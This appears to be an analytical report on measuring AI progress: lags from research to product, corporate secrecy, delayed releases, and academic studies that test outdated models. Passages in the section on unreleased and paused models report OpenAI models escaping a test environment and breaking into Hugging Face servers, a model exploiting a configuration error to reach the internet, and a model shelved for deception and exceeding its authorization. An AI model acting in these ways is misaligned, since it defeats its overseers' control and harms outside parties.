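For example, suppose researchers publish three ideas every year. One reaches a product after one year, one after three years and one after five, and this pattern never changes. The true average lag is always three years. Someone who collects all known lags at the end of 2026 would find the following:

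| Year of publication | Ideas in products by 2026 | Known lags | Average known lag | Ideas not yet used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 3 | 1, 3 and 5 years | 3 years | 0 |
| 2022 | 2 | 1 and 3 years | 2 years | 1 |
| 2023 | 2 | 1 and 3 years | 2 years | 1 |
| 2024 | 1 | 1 year | 1 year | 2 |
| 2025 | 1 | 1 year | 1 year | 2 |

The average time to reach a product appears to fall by two thirds in four years. If the same person repeats the calculation at the end of 2030, the average for ideas from 2025 will have risen to three years, and the apparent fall will show up in ideas from 2026 to 2029 instead. The first-citation times that Tang and colleagues measured on arXiv have the same problem.

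An analyst can correct this by tracking every idea published in a given year (a cohort), including those that no product has used, and comparing cohorts at the same age. In the example, a third of the ideas in each cohort from 2021 to 2024 reach a product within two years, so there is no trend. This comparison leaves out whatever happens to the older cohorts after their second year.

Medical researchers have a method that keeps this information, because they have the same problem with patients who are still alive when a trial ends. The method includes each case for as long as it was observed. All 15 ideas in the table have been public for at least one year, and 5 of them, a third, reached a product after one year. Six of the ideas from 2021 to 2023 were still unused after that, and 3 of them, half, reached a product after three years. One idea from 2021 was still unused at that point, and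 it reached a product after five years. A third of all ideas therefore take one year, half of the remaining two thirds take three, and the last third take five. The average is again three years, which is correct.

Real cohorts would be harder to follow. Many ideas never reach a product and so have no lag to average, which makes the share of ideas in use at each age a better summary. Researchers would also have to list the ideas before knowing which succeed. For AI, they could take a random sample of the preprints that Tang and colleagues counted for 2019 and check which ones companies have since used. Many companies do not disclose which ideas they use, so some ideas would wrongly appear unused.

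Mansfield started from products that had already launched and worked backwards, so the only slow cases he missed were those that took more than 15 years. But this method underestimates the average lag when research is growing, because recent years supply more ideas than earlier ones. Suppose the number of ideas grows by 45% a year, as AI preprints on arXiv did in the late 2010s. For every 100 ideas published one year ago, 48 were published three years ago and 23 five years ago. If ideas are equally likely to take one, three or five years to reach a product, their average lag is three years, but the average for products launched this year is only 2.1 years.

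At 8.8% growth, the rate in the OpenAlex database, the same calculation gives 2.8 years. If a field's growth rose from 8.8% to 45% and stayed there, the lag measured from its products would eventually fall by about a quarter, even if companies used research no faster. Growth in the number of papers can therefore make the lag look shorter, and anyone who cites both as independent evidence of acceleration may be counting the same growth twice.

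### From first launch to wide use

The first product to use a method doesn't show how quickly other fields take it up. In *Where Does AI Innovation Go?*, Liang, Ning and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly methods spread within AI research on music. They collected 6,839 papers from 2015 to April 2026 and had a language model sort them by task, such as generating music or teaching it, and by technical method. They then looked at three recent families of methods: transformers, diffusion models and foundation models, which are large models that people adapt to many uses. For each family, a task's adoption lag is the number of years between the first AI music paper to use such a method and the first paper on that task to use one.

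The average lag was 0.33 years for papers on generating music, 2.33 for finding and analysing music, 3.33 for copyright, safety and ethics, 4.33 for education and 5.00 for health. Liang and colleagues suggest that new methods spread first to tasks with large datasets and standard tests. Research on health or teaching often needs specialists from other fields, data from particular institutions and results that take years to appear.

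These lags run from one paper to another, so they do not show when a product reached a classroom or a clinic. They are also measured from when a method enters music research, which may be some time after its invention. The average for health is too low in one respect, because no paper on music and health had used a diffusion model by the end of the study and the average covers only the other two families. Liang and colleagues report the missing case separately, as the remedy for recent lags requires.

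The size of a field also affects when a new method first appears in it. The collection has 1,522 papers on generating music and only 114 on health. If 2% of papers on every task use a new method in its first year, a task with 100 papers that year has an 87% chance of at least one such paper, while a task with 8 papers has a 15% chance. The smaller task will usually have a longer lag even if its researchers adopt the method just as quickly. Labelling errors can also distort the lag. The language model chose the right category for about 94% of the papers that people checked, and one wrongly labelled early paper can move the recorded first use by years. The ordering of the tasks is plausible, but some of the gap between generation and health probably comes from measuring the lag by the first paper.

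Products also spread unevenly. According to Bengio and colleagues, people have taken up AI faster than they took up the personal computer, and in some countries more than half of the population uses it. Across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, the share is probably below 10%. Many of these countries had access to the same chatbots soon after launch, so the time from research to product was nearly the same for all of them. The differences in use arose after launch, so a measure that stops there doesn't include them.

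How quickly a product becomes widely used after launch depends on who has to agree to its use. Google could apply BERT to a tenth of American searches without asking users. A programmer can try a new coding assistant the day it comes out and run the code for a quick but incomplete check of whether it works. A hospital using the same underlying model for diagnosis may first need evidence from patients, regulatory approval and changes to its records system. Better models shorten few of these steps, so healthcare could remain years behind programming in adopting AI even if every new method reached its first product within a month.

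## Research and models that companies hold back

Measuring the lag from research to product requires two public dates, one for the method and one for the product. Companies keep many methods and some finished models private, so counts of papers and launches leave them out. Because the hidden share changes over time, these counts can rise faster or slower while the work continues at the same pace.

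### University papers and company models

Stanford HAI reports that 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025 came from industry alone and one from academia. It also reports that academia produced 68.1% of 2024 AI publications with known author affiliations, and industry 11.5%. A paper count therefore mostly reflects university research. Companies use that research too, but growth in the number of papers can't show whether research inside companies is speeding up.

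Industry also produced only 6 of the 100 most-cited AI publications of 2024, down from 19 for 2022. Companies may have stopped publishing their best work, but some of the drop may come from more joint work. Google alone contributed to seven of the top 100 in 2024, so at least one of its papers must fall into another category, such as collaborations with universities. The 2024 list could still change as citations accumulate.

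The evidence is stronger that companies have become more secretive about the models themselves. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, whereas in 2020 about as many models came with open training code as without it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the number of parameters (adjustable numbers), the amount of training data or the training time for some of their largest systems.

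This secrecy has already produced a misleading trend. Published parameter counts have stayed near one trillion for three years, but Stanford HAI thinks this probably understates the real growth, because the leading companies stopped reporting them. Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, has kept rising. Outsiders can estimate it from the hardware a company used, or from the model's design and the amount of training data. When neither is known, Epoch AI can infer it from benchmark scores by comparing the model with others whose compute is known. That last estimate can't serve as an independent check on capability, because benchmark scores are already a measure of capability.

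Companies are also less likely to follow a preprint with formal publication. In *Towards Industrial Convergence*, Houssard (2025) checked which of about 9,250 papers with public code, drawn from four areas of AI, had been formally published. The share was 23.2% for academic teams, 14.3% for mixed teams and 4.7% for company-only teams. Papers with at least one company author also took longer to be formally published, 1.17 years on average against 0.97. Houssard's explanation is that company researchers depend less on publications and can be choosier about where they publish.

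An index of journals therefore misses more company research than arXiv does, but this can't distort measured growth much. If company teams wrote 20% of such preprints instead of 5%, and universities wrote the rest, the share reaching formal publication would fall only from about 22% to 19.5%. Papers that companies never post could matter more, but Houssard's sample includes only papers that were already public.

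### A falling transparency score

Researchers at Stanford and other universities have scored AI companies' openness since 2023. Their Foundation Model Transparency Index has 100 indicators, such as whether a company discloses how much computing it used to train its main model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025.

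Much of this fall comes from changes in the index. The researchers scored Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Midjourney for the first time, and these four averaged only about 22 points. That estimate is based on the scores and group averages in the paper and Meta's score of 31 in Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. Without the four, the 2025 average would be about 49, so they account for roughly half of the fall. At least five companies also left the list.

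According to Stanford CRFM's project website, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the researchers also made the scoring stricter by raising the standard for several indicators and adding new ones. They had to gather the information themselves for six companies, including Anthropic and Mistral, whereas in 2024 every company had submitted a report. Companies that prepare their own reports score considerably higher. The earlier rise, from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, came largely from asking companies for those reports.

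Still, companies did become more secretive in some respects. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Among the six companies scored in all three years, Meta and OpenAI fell from first and second in 2023 to last and second-to-last in 2025. Stricter scoring could lower every company's points, but it doesn't readily explain this reversal.

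### Delayed papers

Google published the transformer paper in 2017, and rivals built their language models on it. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, had become much less willing to share such research. The passage reproduced in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) describes a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing, and one researcher could not imagine the company releasing the transformer paper today. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) says the newspaper relied on seven current and former DeepMind scientists.

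Researchers said that, besides ideas competitors could use, DeepMind had held back results in which Google's models compared badly with others, and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. Leaving out unfavourable comparisons makes a company's models look better than they are, so secrecy doesn't always make progress look slower.

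A person close to DeepMind said that the company does not block security research, but gives other firms time to fix flaws before it publishes them, according to elbalad.news' Arabic summary of the reporting, *DeepMind تؤجل نشر أبحاث الذكاء الاصطناعي لمنح جوجل ميزة تنافسية*. In August 2026 Helen King, a DeepMind vice-president, said that outside publication remained important and would continue to have support, according to the Russian-language article *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (2026). King was talking about a team that assesses the risks of Google's models, so her assurance is weak evidence about papers on new methods.

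Meta made a similar change at FAIR, its fundamental research laboratory, where work now has to pass an additional review before publication, Huang and Weinberg report in *A Meta Change on Publishing Research Causes a Stir*. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun reportedly clashed with the company over new publication rules*, the change contributed to a dispute with Yann LeCun, Meta's best-known researcher, who considered stepping down. Heise's *FAIR* reports that a Meta spokesperson replied that the company had not prevented researchers from publishing. An extra review can delay a paper without stopping it, so both accounts can be true.

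Publication counts can rise and fall even if a laboratory only delays its papers and eventually publishes them all. Suppose a laboratory finishes ten papers every month. At the start of year 1 it begins to hold each paper for six months, and at the start of year 3 it ends the delay and publishes all the papers it is holding.

| Year | Papers finished | Papers published | Change in published papers |
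|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 120 | |
| 1 | 120 | 60 | −50% |
| 2 | 120 | 120 | +100% |
| 3 | 120 | 180 | +50% |
| 4 | 120 | 120 | −33% |

The laboratory works at the same pace throughout. The embargo makes its research look slower only in the first year, while the backlog builds up. Clearing the backlog makes it look faster, and the year after that looks like a slump.

One laboratory's embargo would hardly change the worldwide number of AI publications. Industry writes only 11.5% of them, so if every company delayed every paper by six months, the total in the first year would be at most about 6% lower. That would nearly cancel the 6.3% growth of 2024, but DeepMind's strategic papers are a tiny part of industry's output, though they may be among the year's most important papers.

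An embargo also shortens the measured lag between research and products. If Google finishes a method in January and launches a product with it in July, the lag is six months when the paper comes out immediately. It is zero when Google holds the paper until July. If the product launches in May and the paper still comes out in July, the lag is minus two months. Secrecy can therefore make research look slower and its use in products look faster.

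Companies sometimes launch a model before they publish the documents that describe it. Google was late with the safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and British lawmakers accused it of a breach of trust over the delay (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust*). If a company never publishes a method, as with o1's full training procedure, nobody can calculate the lag between publication and launch. An average lag therefore includes only the methods that companies chose to reveal, which may have reached products sooner or later than the secret ones.

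### Models without a public launch

A company can use and test a model long before outsiders have access to it. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a closed environment during a cybersecurity test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Slovenian article *Prepameten model umetne inteligence* reports that one of the two was unreleased.

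OpenAI determined on 7 August that its Astra model might have critical cybersecurity capabilities, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, according to Franzen's *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (2026). A graph that plots models by release date therefore shows Astra's capability at least 27 days late.

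Like the lag from research to product, this delay affects the measured pace only while it is changing. If it shrinks, progress looks faster, and if it grows, progress looks slower:

apparent pace = true pace × (1 − increase in the delay per year, in years)

If a company's best internal model improves by 12 points in a year, while the delay before release grows from one month to four, the public sees only nine months of progress that year, or 9 points.

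A restricted release makes it harder to say when the delay ends. Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to a small number of trusted organisations, so it would appear in a count of announced models but not in a count of models open to the public. At the end of September 2026, Google said it would give the American government first access to its new frontier model and collect testers' feedback before opening it to the public. Two careful trackers could give that model different launch dates and so measure different delays.

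### OpenAI's pauses and its cancelled model

OpenAI's record for the autumn of 2026 shows how much launches can differ from the work behind them. The table combines OpenAI's list of releases with press reports.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Adds to a launch count? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra released | Yes |
| 20 September | Training of the most capable models paused | No |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Sol and Luna released | Yes |
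| 28 September | GPT-6.1 Astra shelved | No |
| 29 September | GPT-6.1 Sol released | Yes |
| 1 October | Training resumed | No |
| 26 October | GPT-6.1 Terra released | Yes |
| 4 November | Images 2.6, an image generator, released | If image models count |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol released | Yes |

OpenAI launched something every 15 days on average, or every 19 days excluding the image generator. The Astra line alone had a gap of 75 days between launches.

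Two launches took place during OpenAI's training pause. OpenAI had stopped training after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and it resumed 11 days later, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It did not announce the restart until 23 October, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports, so for three weeks outsiders had no reason to think that training was under way.

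This was the second pause in two months. In August OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and it kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It said stricter security had significantly delayed frontier research. Help Net Security also reports that new monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers, so OpenAI could run those models about 17% less on the same hardware. Pauses and monitoring slow the work, but the effect on launches may not be visible for months, or at all if the company has other models ready.

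A cancelled launch has the opposite effect, because the model exists but never enters the count. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that OpenAI had planned to release the model in October but shelved it because internal tests showed more deceptive behaviour than in its predecessor and a tendency to go beyond the tasks it had permission to do. If it had come out on 15 October, the Astra line would have had gaps of 42 and 33 days between releases instead of one gap of 75 days.

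OpenAI said GPT-6.1 Astra was otherwise an improvement that wrote better and managed complex jobs alone, and it hoped to reuse the base model for later versions, as Digital Trends reports in *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*. According to OpenAI's own figures, which Rojas (2026) repeats in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, the replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost. The shelved model may already have had some of that gain in September.

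Whether the shelved model should count as progress depends on what is being measured. Someone worried about what AI systems could do if they escaped control should count it. But a model that misreports its own work may be no better for customers than its predecessor, even if it scores higher on tests. OpenAI described the problem partly as one of quality, saying the model wasn't as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" (Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026)).

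A company can also delay a launch because the model is weak. Fortune's *How stalled models missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026) describes such trouble at Google DeepMind, where an engineer spoke of "a big internal debacle". Correcting for delayed launches by assuming that every late model is strong would overestimate Google's progress. Outsiders usually have only the company's explanation, and a company has an obvious reason to say that a model is too risky to release rather than admit that it isn't good enough.

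## Academic studies that test outdated models

Once a company releases a model, outsiders can test it themselves instead of relying on the company's account. Academics publish thousands of such tests a year, on tasks from diagnosing patients to writing code. But publication is slow, and companies often release better models before the results appear. *Beyond GPT-4*, a commentary on one such test, says that clinical research advances over years and language models over months. The study it discusses used GPT-4 to edit and check clinical guidelines, and by the time the results came out, newer models were already much better at catching errors.

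Two studies from 2026 found a growing gap between the models that academics test and the latest models available. One measured the gap in points of capability and the other in time. Faster AI progress could be the cause, but research may also have become slower, or researchers may be choosing older or cheaper models.

### Measuring the distance to the frontier

Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, compared the models that papers test with the best model available at the time. They searched OpenAlex, an open database that Stanford HAI also uses, for papers from January 2022 to the start of April 2026 that matched terms such as "LLM", "ChatGPT" or "Claude". The search returned 112,303 records. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, read each title and abstract and accepted 18,574 papers that tested at least one named language model on a practical task and gave a numerical result.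 Most are about medicine or miscellaneous topics, and the rest cover law, coding, education and scientific reasoning.

For each paper, the researchers then calculated a gap in ECI points, Epoch AI's measure of capability:

1. They took the paper's main model. If a paper tested several, this was normally the one with the highest ECI score.
2. They dated the test. If the full text stated a date, they used it. Otherwise they assumed that the test took place 180 days before publication, or on the day of the model's release if that was later.
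3. They looked up the highest ECI score among models that the public could use on that date.
4. They subtracted the main model's score from it.

For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130. A paper that tested it in September 2025, when GPT-5 led with 150, would have a gap of 20 points.

Gringras and Salahshoor preregistered the study by depositing their hypotheses and rules of analysis in a public registry before they posted the paper. Preregistration limits researchers' freedom to adjust an analysis until it gives the result they want. Gringras and Salahshoor also coded 450 papers by hand, independently of each other, to check the software's answers. An earlier program had already judged all of these papers relevant, so the check can't measure how many relevant papers the software missed.

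### A median gap of ten points

The median gap was 10.45 points across the 12,668 papers for which it could be calculated. The middle half of the papers were between 1.12 and 16.72 points behind, and about one in six had tested the best model available. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, which are one major version and one price tier apart, differ by 7.9 points. The median gap ranged from 3.09 points in scientific reasoning to 12.63 in education.

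The gap also widened by 4.07 points with each year of publication. The frontier rose by about 12.5 points a year from March 2023 to April 2026, so the models tested in the papers improved by roughly 8.4 points a year. Someone who followed AI only through these papers would have seen about two thirds of the frontier's progress.

The most common main models show the same delay:

| Year of publication | Most tested | Second most tested |
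|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo (713 papers) | GPT-4 (581) |
| 2024 | GPT-4 (1,354) | GPT-3.5 Turbo (894) |
| 2025 | GPT-4o (1,199) | GPT-4 (1,148) |
| 2026, to April | GPT-4o (258) | GPT-4 (206) |

GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and GPT-4o in May 2024. Three years after its release, GPT-4 was still the second most common choice.

### Older models and cheaper ones

A tested model can be weaker than the best available models because it is old or because it is a cheaper version of a current model. *Comparative evaluation of large language models for esophageal cancer patient education*, for instance, tested DeepSeek-V4 Flash and ChatGPT-5.5 Instant. Both were recent, but neither was its maker's strongest model.

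Gringras and Salahshoor tried to separate the two causes by looking for papers whose main model had a stronger sibling, meaning a higher-scoring model from the same family that was available at the time of the test and had come out within 90 days of the main model. In the 4,014 papers they found, the sibling scored a median of 12.63 points higher. This suggests that researchers who choose the cheaper version give up as much capability as a generation of progress adds.

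That figure isn't robust, though. In 2,588 of these papers, the pair is GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, because the database dates the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo exactly 90 days after GPT-4. OpenAI dates GPT-4 one day earlier, which puts the pair outside the window and lowers the median to 8.54 points. ChatGPT had also been running on GPT-3.5 since November 2022, so GPT-3.5 Turbo could equally count as an older model. On Artificial Analysis's index, the median distance between siblings is zero. The study therefore can't reliably show how much of the 10.45 points is due to age and how much to price.

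Test settings can also make a model perform worse. Many reasoning models let the user switch reasoning off, which usually makes their answers worse. Of the papers on such models whose full text was readable, only 21.2% stated whether reasoning was on. The gap in ECI points doesn't reflect a paper's test settings, because the index uses each model's best result on a benchmark under any settings. The gap is therefore zero for a paper that tests the world's best model with reasoning off.

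Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate how much settings can matter by starting from Claude Opus 4.6's score of 80.8% on a programming benchmark and applying nine downgrades, such as removing tools and using simpler prompts. The score falls to 9.9%. But six of the steps are estimates, and the three measured ones also switch to an older model, so this is closer to a thought experiment than a measurement.

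### The unknown date of the test

The largest uncertainty is when the tests took place. Of the 4,757 papers for which Gringras and Salahshoor had usable full texts, only 18.4% stated an evaluation date. The share was 28% in medicine and 5% in coding. For papers that stated no date, the gap depends on the assumed delay of 180 days.

A longer assumed delay makes the gap smaller because it places the test earlier, when the frontier was lower. The median gap is 14.84 points with no delay and 3.83 points with a delay of 365 days. That 11-point difference is nearly as much as the frontier gained in an average year.

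The 180-day figure comes from earlier research on how long papers take from submission to publication. Gringras and Salahshoor use typical delays of 97 days for scientific reasoning, 155 for coding, 189 for medicine and 231 for education. Researchers also need time to analyse their results and write the paper before they submit it, so 180 days is probably too short for journal articles. That would make the median of 10.45 too high.

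Preprints can appear much sooner. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, a preprint from November 2026, includes tests of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which both came out that September. The 180-day rule works fairly well for such papers because it never dates a test before the model's release.

For the 746 papers that state a date and tested a model with an ECI score, the median gap is only 3.52 points. There are at least three possible reasons:

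- Authors who report the date may be more careful in general and choose better models.
- The papers with readable full texts come disproportionately from 2023 and 2024, when the gap was smaller.
- The real delay may be longer than 180 days, in which case the gap for the other papers is too large.

One way to test the last explanation is to apply the 180-day rule to these 746 papers and compare the result with the gap at the true dates. If the rule also gave these papers a median near 10 points, the assumed delay would explain most of the difference.

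### Why the sign is firmer than the size

The median gap is positive under every assumed delay, in every field and on all three capability scales that Gringras and Salahshoor tried. But a positive median is easy to get. The frontier is by definition the highest-scoring model, so a paper can match it but, apart from a few oddities in the dates, can't beat it. The median is therefore positive whenever more than half of the papers tested any other model. Gringras and Salahshoor accept that their test of this hypothesis is close to a tautology and ask readers to look at the size of the gap instead, but the missing dates leave that size uncertain.

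The gap's growth is more informative, because the definition doesn't require the gap to widen. It widened on every scale and under every assumed delay, though by as little as 1.83 points a year on the ECI under one assumption.

Assuming a constant delay could also create some of this growth. Suppose the real time from test to publication rose from six months to twelve over three years, perhaps because journals had more submissions to review. The 180-day rule would be right at the start, but by the end it would date each test six months too late. At 12.5 points a year, it would then overstate the gap by about 6 points. This error alone would make the gap appear to widen by about 2 points a year, even if researchers chose equally up-to-date models throughout.

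### Coverage, "ChatGPT" and departures from the plan

Gringras and Salahshoor sampled papers from two large OpenAlex topics and estimate that their search caught about 60% of the relevant papers in those topics. The missed papers tested slightly older models, if anything, so including them would probably not shrink the gap. The main analysis also leaves out almost a third of the accepted papers, mostly because none of their models had an ECI score. No main model in the remaining papers was adapted by its developers for medicine, law or teaching, so the result does not apply to such specialised systems.

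A more serious problem is that many papers identify the model they tested only as "ChatGPT". OpenAI has replaced the model behind ChatGPT several times, but the registered rule treats the bare name as GPT-3.5 Turbo from June 2023. Among the papers from 2025 and 2026, 995 have GPT-3.5 or an older model as their main model, with a median gap of about 29 points. Only 207 of them name GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and most of the others say only "ChatGPT". Many of the papers that look most outdated may therefore have tested a much newer model.

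When Gringras and Salahshoor interpreted the name according to the date, the overall median fell only to 9.01. The effect on the trend may be larger, because the label was usually right in 2023 but became less accurate as OpenAI updated ChatGPT. The error therefore grows over time and probably exaggerates the widening.

The researchers also departed from their registered plan, and they list the departures in detail. They had planned to use GPT-5.4-mini to read the papers but switched to DeepSeek's model to save money and cover more papers. They had also promised to stop if the two human coders' agreement about each paper's main model fell below 0.80 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is agreement no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The coders reached 0.681. The researchers continued because the check they ran returned 0.896, but that check effectively measured whether the coders agreed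 that the paper named a model at all.

They later mechanically applied the rule of taking the highest-scoring model, without repeating the human check. The plan called for an independent third person to settle the coders' disagreements, but one coder directed a language model to do it instead.

These departures make the size of the gap less certain, but they are unlikely to have created it. The median is 10.45 using the least outdated model that each paper lists and 14.01 using the most outdated. In the hand-coded sample, the median is 12.63 when a person picks the main model and 9.75 under the mechanical rule, so the rule tends to make papers look more up to date than human coding does.

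### A wider gap with models of constant age

Even an accurate measurement of a widening gap would not show that academics had become slower. Suppose they always test models that were the best available nine months earlier. The gap is then whatever the frontier gained in those nine months:

gap = age of the tested model in years × frontier's gain per year

The gap is 0.75 × 6 = 4.5 points if the frontier gains 6 points a year, and 0.75 × 14 = 10.5 points if it gains 14. The gap more than doubles even though the researchers work just as fast and choose their models in the same way. The frontier has advanced at roughly both of these speeds at different times.

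The gap would stop growing once the frontier settled at its new speed. In this example, it widens by 6 points within nine months and then stays at 10.5. A gap that widens by 4.07 points a year grows by about 12 points over three years, so with these numbers the faster frontier accounts for only about half of that growth. The rest would have to come from older or cheaper models, or from errors such as those described above.

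Steady progress at the frontier could also explain the whole trend. If the frontier gained 12.5 points a year and the tested models became about four months older each year, the gap would widen by 4.07 points a year.

The gap in ECI points between the models a study tests and the frontier depends on both the age of the models and the speed of the frontier, so a wider gap could come from either. The gap also isn't independent evidence that AI is accelerating, because the frontier's speed is calculated from the same ECI scores. Anyone can check those scores directly to see whether the frontier sped up.

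### The age of models in medical research

When a model's age is measured in time, the result doesn't depend on how fast the frontier moves. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) measured age this way for 11,628 records from January 2023 to June 2026 in PubMed, the main database of medical literature. The number of records grew from 52 in the first quarter to 2,346 in the last, or about 27% per quarter, doubling roughly every nine months.

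Their measure, the evaluation lag, is the number of quarters between the release of the newest model named in a record and the publication of the study. They could calculate it for 5,775 records with a model named in the title or abstract. The average lag rose from 1.33 quarters to 6.08, or from about four months to eighteen.

Part of this rise was unavoidable. ChatGPT was only a few months old at the start of 2023, so the first studies of it could not have a long lag. A model that receives no updates also becomes one quarter older every quarter, which raises the average even if researchers keep studying the same mix of models. Bin Tareaf and colleagues calculated that if each family of models had kept its 2023 share of the research, the average lag would have grown by 0.753 quarters per quarter and reached 10.92 quarters. It actually grew by 0.329 quarters per quarter, so researchers' moves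 to newer models offset about 56% of the ageing (1 − 0.329/0.753 ≈ 0.56).

The medical lag grows by 0.329 quarters per quarter, or about four months a year. The same rate of ageing would explain the widening gap in *Frontier Lag* if the frontier had moved at a steady speed. The match is partly luck, because *Frontier Lag* covers several fields and measures the gap at the time of the test, while the medical lag runs until publication and so includes the publishing delay. Still, medical studies do seem to describe older models than they used to, which a faster frontier alone would not cause.

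The lag has errors of its own, and several of them make it too long:

- A record that says only "ChatGPT" counts as GPT-3.5, whose last listed release was in early 2023. GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT together account for 2,070 records, with a median lag of eight quarters.
- The list of releases stops at the end of 2025. A paper from May 2026 that tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, released that February, counts as having used a model from late 2025.
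- The list treats Kimi as discontinued after 2023, although Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 in July 2025.

The ChatGPT label can't explain the whole trend, because the lag still grew by 0.237 quarters per quarter among records that name at least one family with releases since 2024. However, Bin Tareaf and colleagues registered their study only after finishing the analysis, so registration did not limit their choices the way it partly did for *Frontier Lag*.

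### Slow trials or old choices

The most rigorous medical studies had some of the longest lags. Randomised trials decide by chance which participants use the AI system, so that the groups are otherwise comparable. The median lag between the release of the model named in a study and the study's publication was 21 months for randomised trials and three months for preprints. Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the choice of model, rather than to the time trials need for approval, recruitment and follow-up. In their data, 62% of the trials tested a discontinued model family, compared with 16% of preprints. Among studies of families still in development, trials and preprints had almost the same lag.

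This comparison can't rule out slow trials, because its method removes much of the delay it is supposed to detect. If a model family is still in development, the lag is measured from the family's latest release before publication, even if the study tested an older version. A trial that tested the original GPT-4 from March 2023 and appeared in the second quarter of 2025 has a lag of zero, because OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in that quarter.

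The discontinued group has the opposite problem, because it can include trials that began with a current model. If a team started a two-year trial with GPT-3.5 in early 2023, its paper would count as a study of a discontinued model. Some trials may also be in this group only because they were reported as using "ChatGPT" with no version. Half of the trials that named a model gave no version or other identifying detail. The comparison among current families includes only 22 trials, and Bin Tareaf and colleagues say that it does not rule out an effect of slow research.

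Either way, trials could usefully follow their suggestion to name the newest model at registration, or to treat the model as a replaceable part, so that the results remain relevant after an update. Test materials can be reusable too. *Optimizing theranostics chatbots with context-augmented large language models* describes tests of chatbots for a branch of medicine that combines diagnosis and treatment. The researchers ran the tests in May 2024 on models that included some of the highest-ranked at the time, and designed the procedure so that others could repeat it with later models and different questions.

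### When an older model is the right choice

Researchers need old models to answer some questions, such as how models have changed over time. *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?* (2025) compares three leading models from each of three dates: December 2023, September 2024 and June 2025. Such a study would not look outdated in *Frontier Lag*, which assesses each paper by its highest-scoring model.

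An old model can also show whether a newer one has memorised the answers. A model learns from text collected up to a cutoff date, so if the correct answers appeared online before then, it may simply repeat them. *Can large language models predict public perceptions of support for climate action* checks for this by giving the same questions to models whose training data ended before the survey results were published. If these older models do about as well as the newer ones, memorisation is less likely to explain the newer models' success.

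People also don't always use the best model. A hospital that has installed a particular system needs to know how well that system works, even if a better one came out last month. Patients who ask a free chatbot about cancer may get a fast, cheap model, so doctors can learn more about the advice their patients receive from a test of that model than from a test of the best one. Some institutions can't send confidential records to an outside company and need a small model that runs on their own computers. In all these cases, it can be sensible to test a model that scores many ECI points below the best one.

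The gap is a problem when a paper presents an old or cheap model as representative of AI in general. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts word their conclusions as claims about AI or language models as a class. This estimate uses human coding to correct for the software's errors, and it ranges from about 50% to 59% depending on whose coding is used. In the uncorrected data, the odds of such a claim rose by about 23% with each year of publication. A reader who sees only the abstract may mistake a result about GPT-4o mini for one about the best systems of 2026.

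### Reading old tests today

An older model's successes are better evidence about current models than its failures. If GPT-4 could do a task in 2023, a current frontier model probably can too, although newer models sometimes get worse at particular things. If GPT-4 failed, the result shows little about current models until someone repeats the test on them. The old study is still useful because it shows which mistakes to look for. *Beyond GPT-4* describes the guideline study as valuable for this reason, but cautions against treating it as a verdict on language models in general.

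Gringras and Salahshoor expected papers with negative conclusions to test models further behind the frontier than papers with positive ones, but they found no such pattern. The estimated difference was 0.29 points in the opposite direction and was not distinguishable from zero. This suggests that outdated models affect favourable and unfavourable papers about equally, so it would be a mistake to dismiss unfavourable results as the product of weak models. Those results may still not hold for current models, since nobody repeated the tests.

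Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item reporting checklist, VERSIO-AI, to make old tests easier to interpret. Its items include the exact model version, the date of the test, the prompts, the tools available to the model and whether reasoning was on. Under their proposal, journals would reject a paper without review if it lacked any of three core items: the model version, the reasoning mode where there is one, and whether the claim concerns the frontier or a particular kind of model.

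Gringras and Salahshoor do not include the evaluation date among these three, although missing dates cause the largest uncertainty in their own study. A separate specification of the checklist does make a missing date grounds for rejection, along with a missing model version, and they acknowledge that they have not yet reconciled this difference. Reporting the date would take only a few words and would let later readers work out which models the researchers could have chosen.

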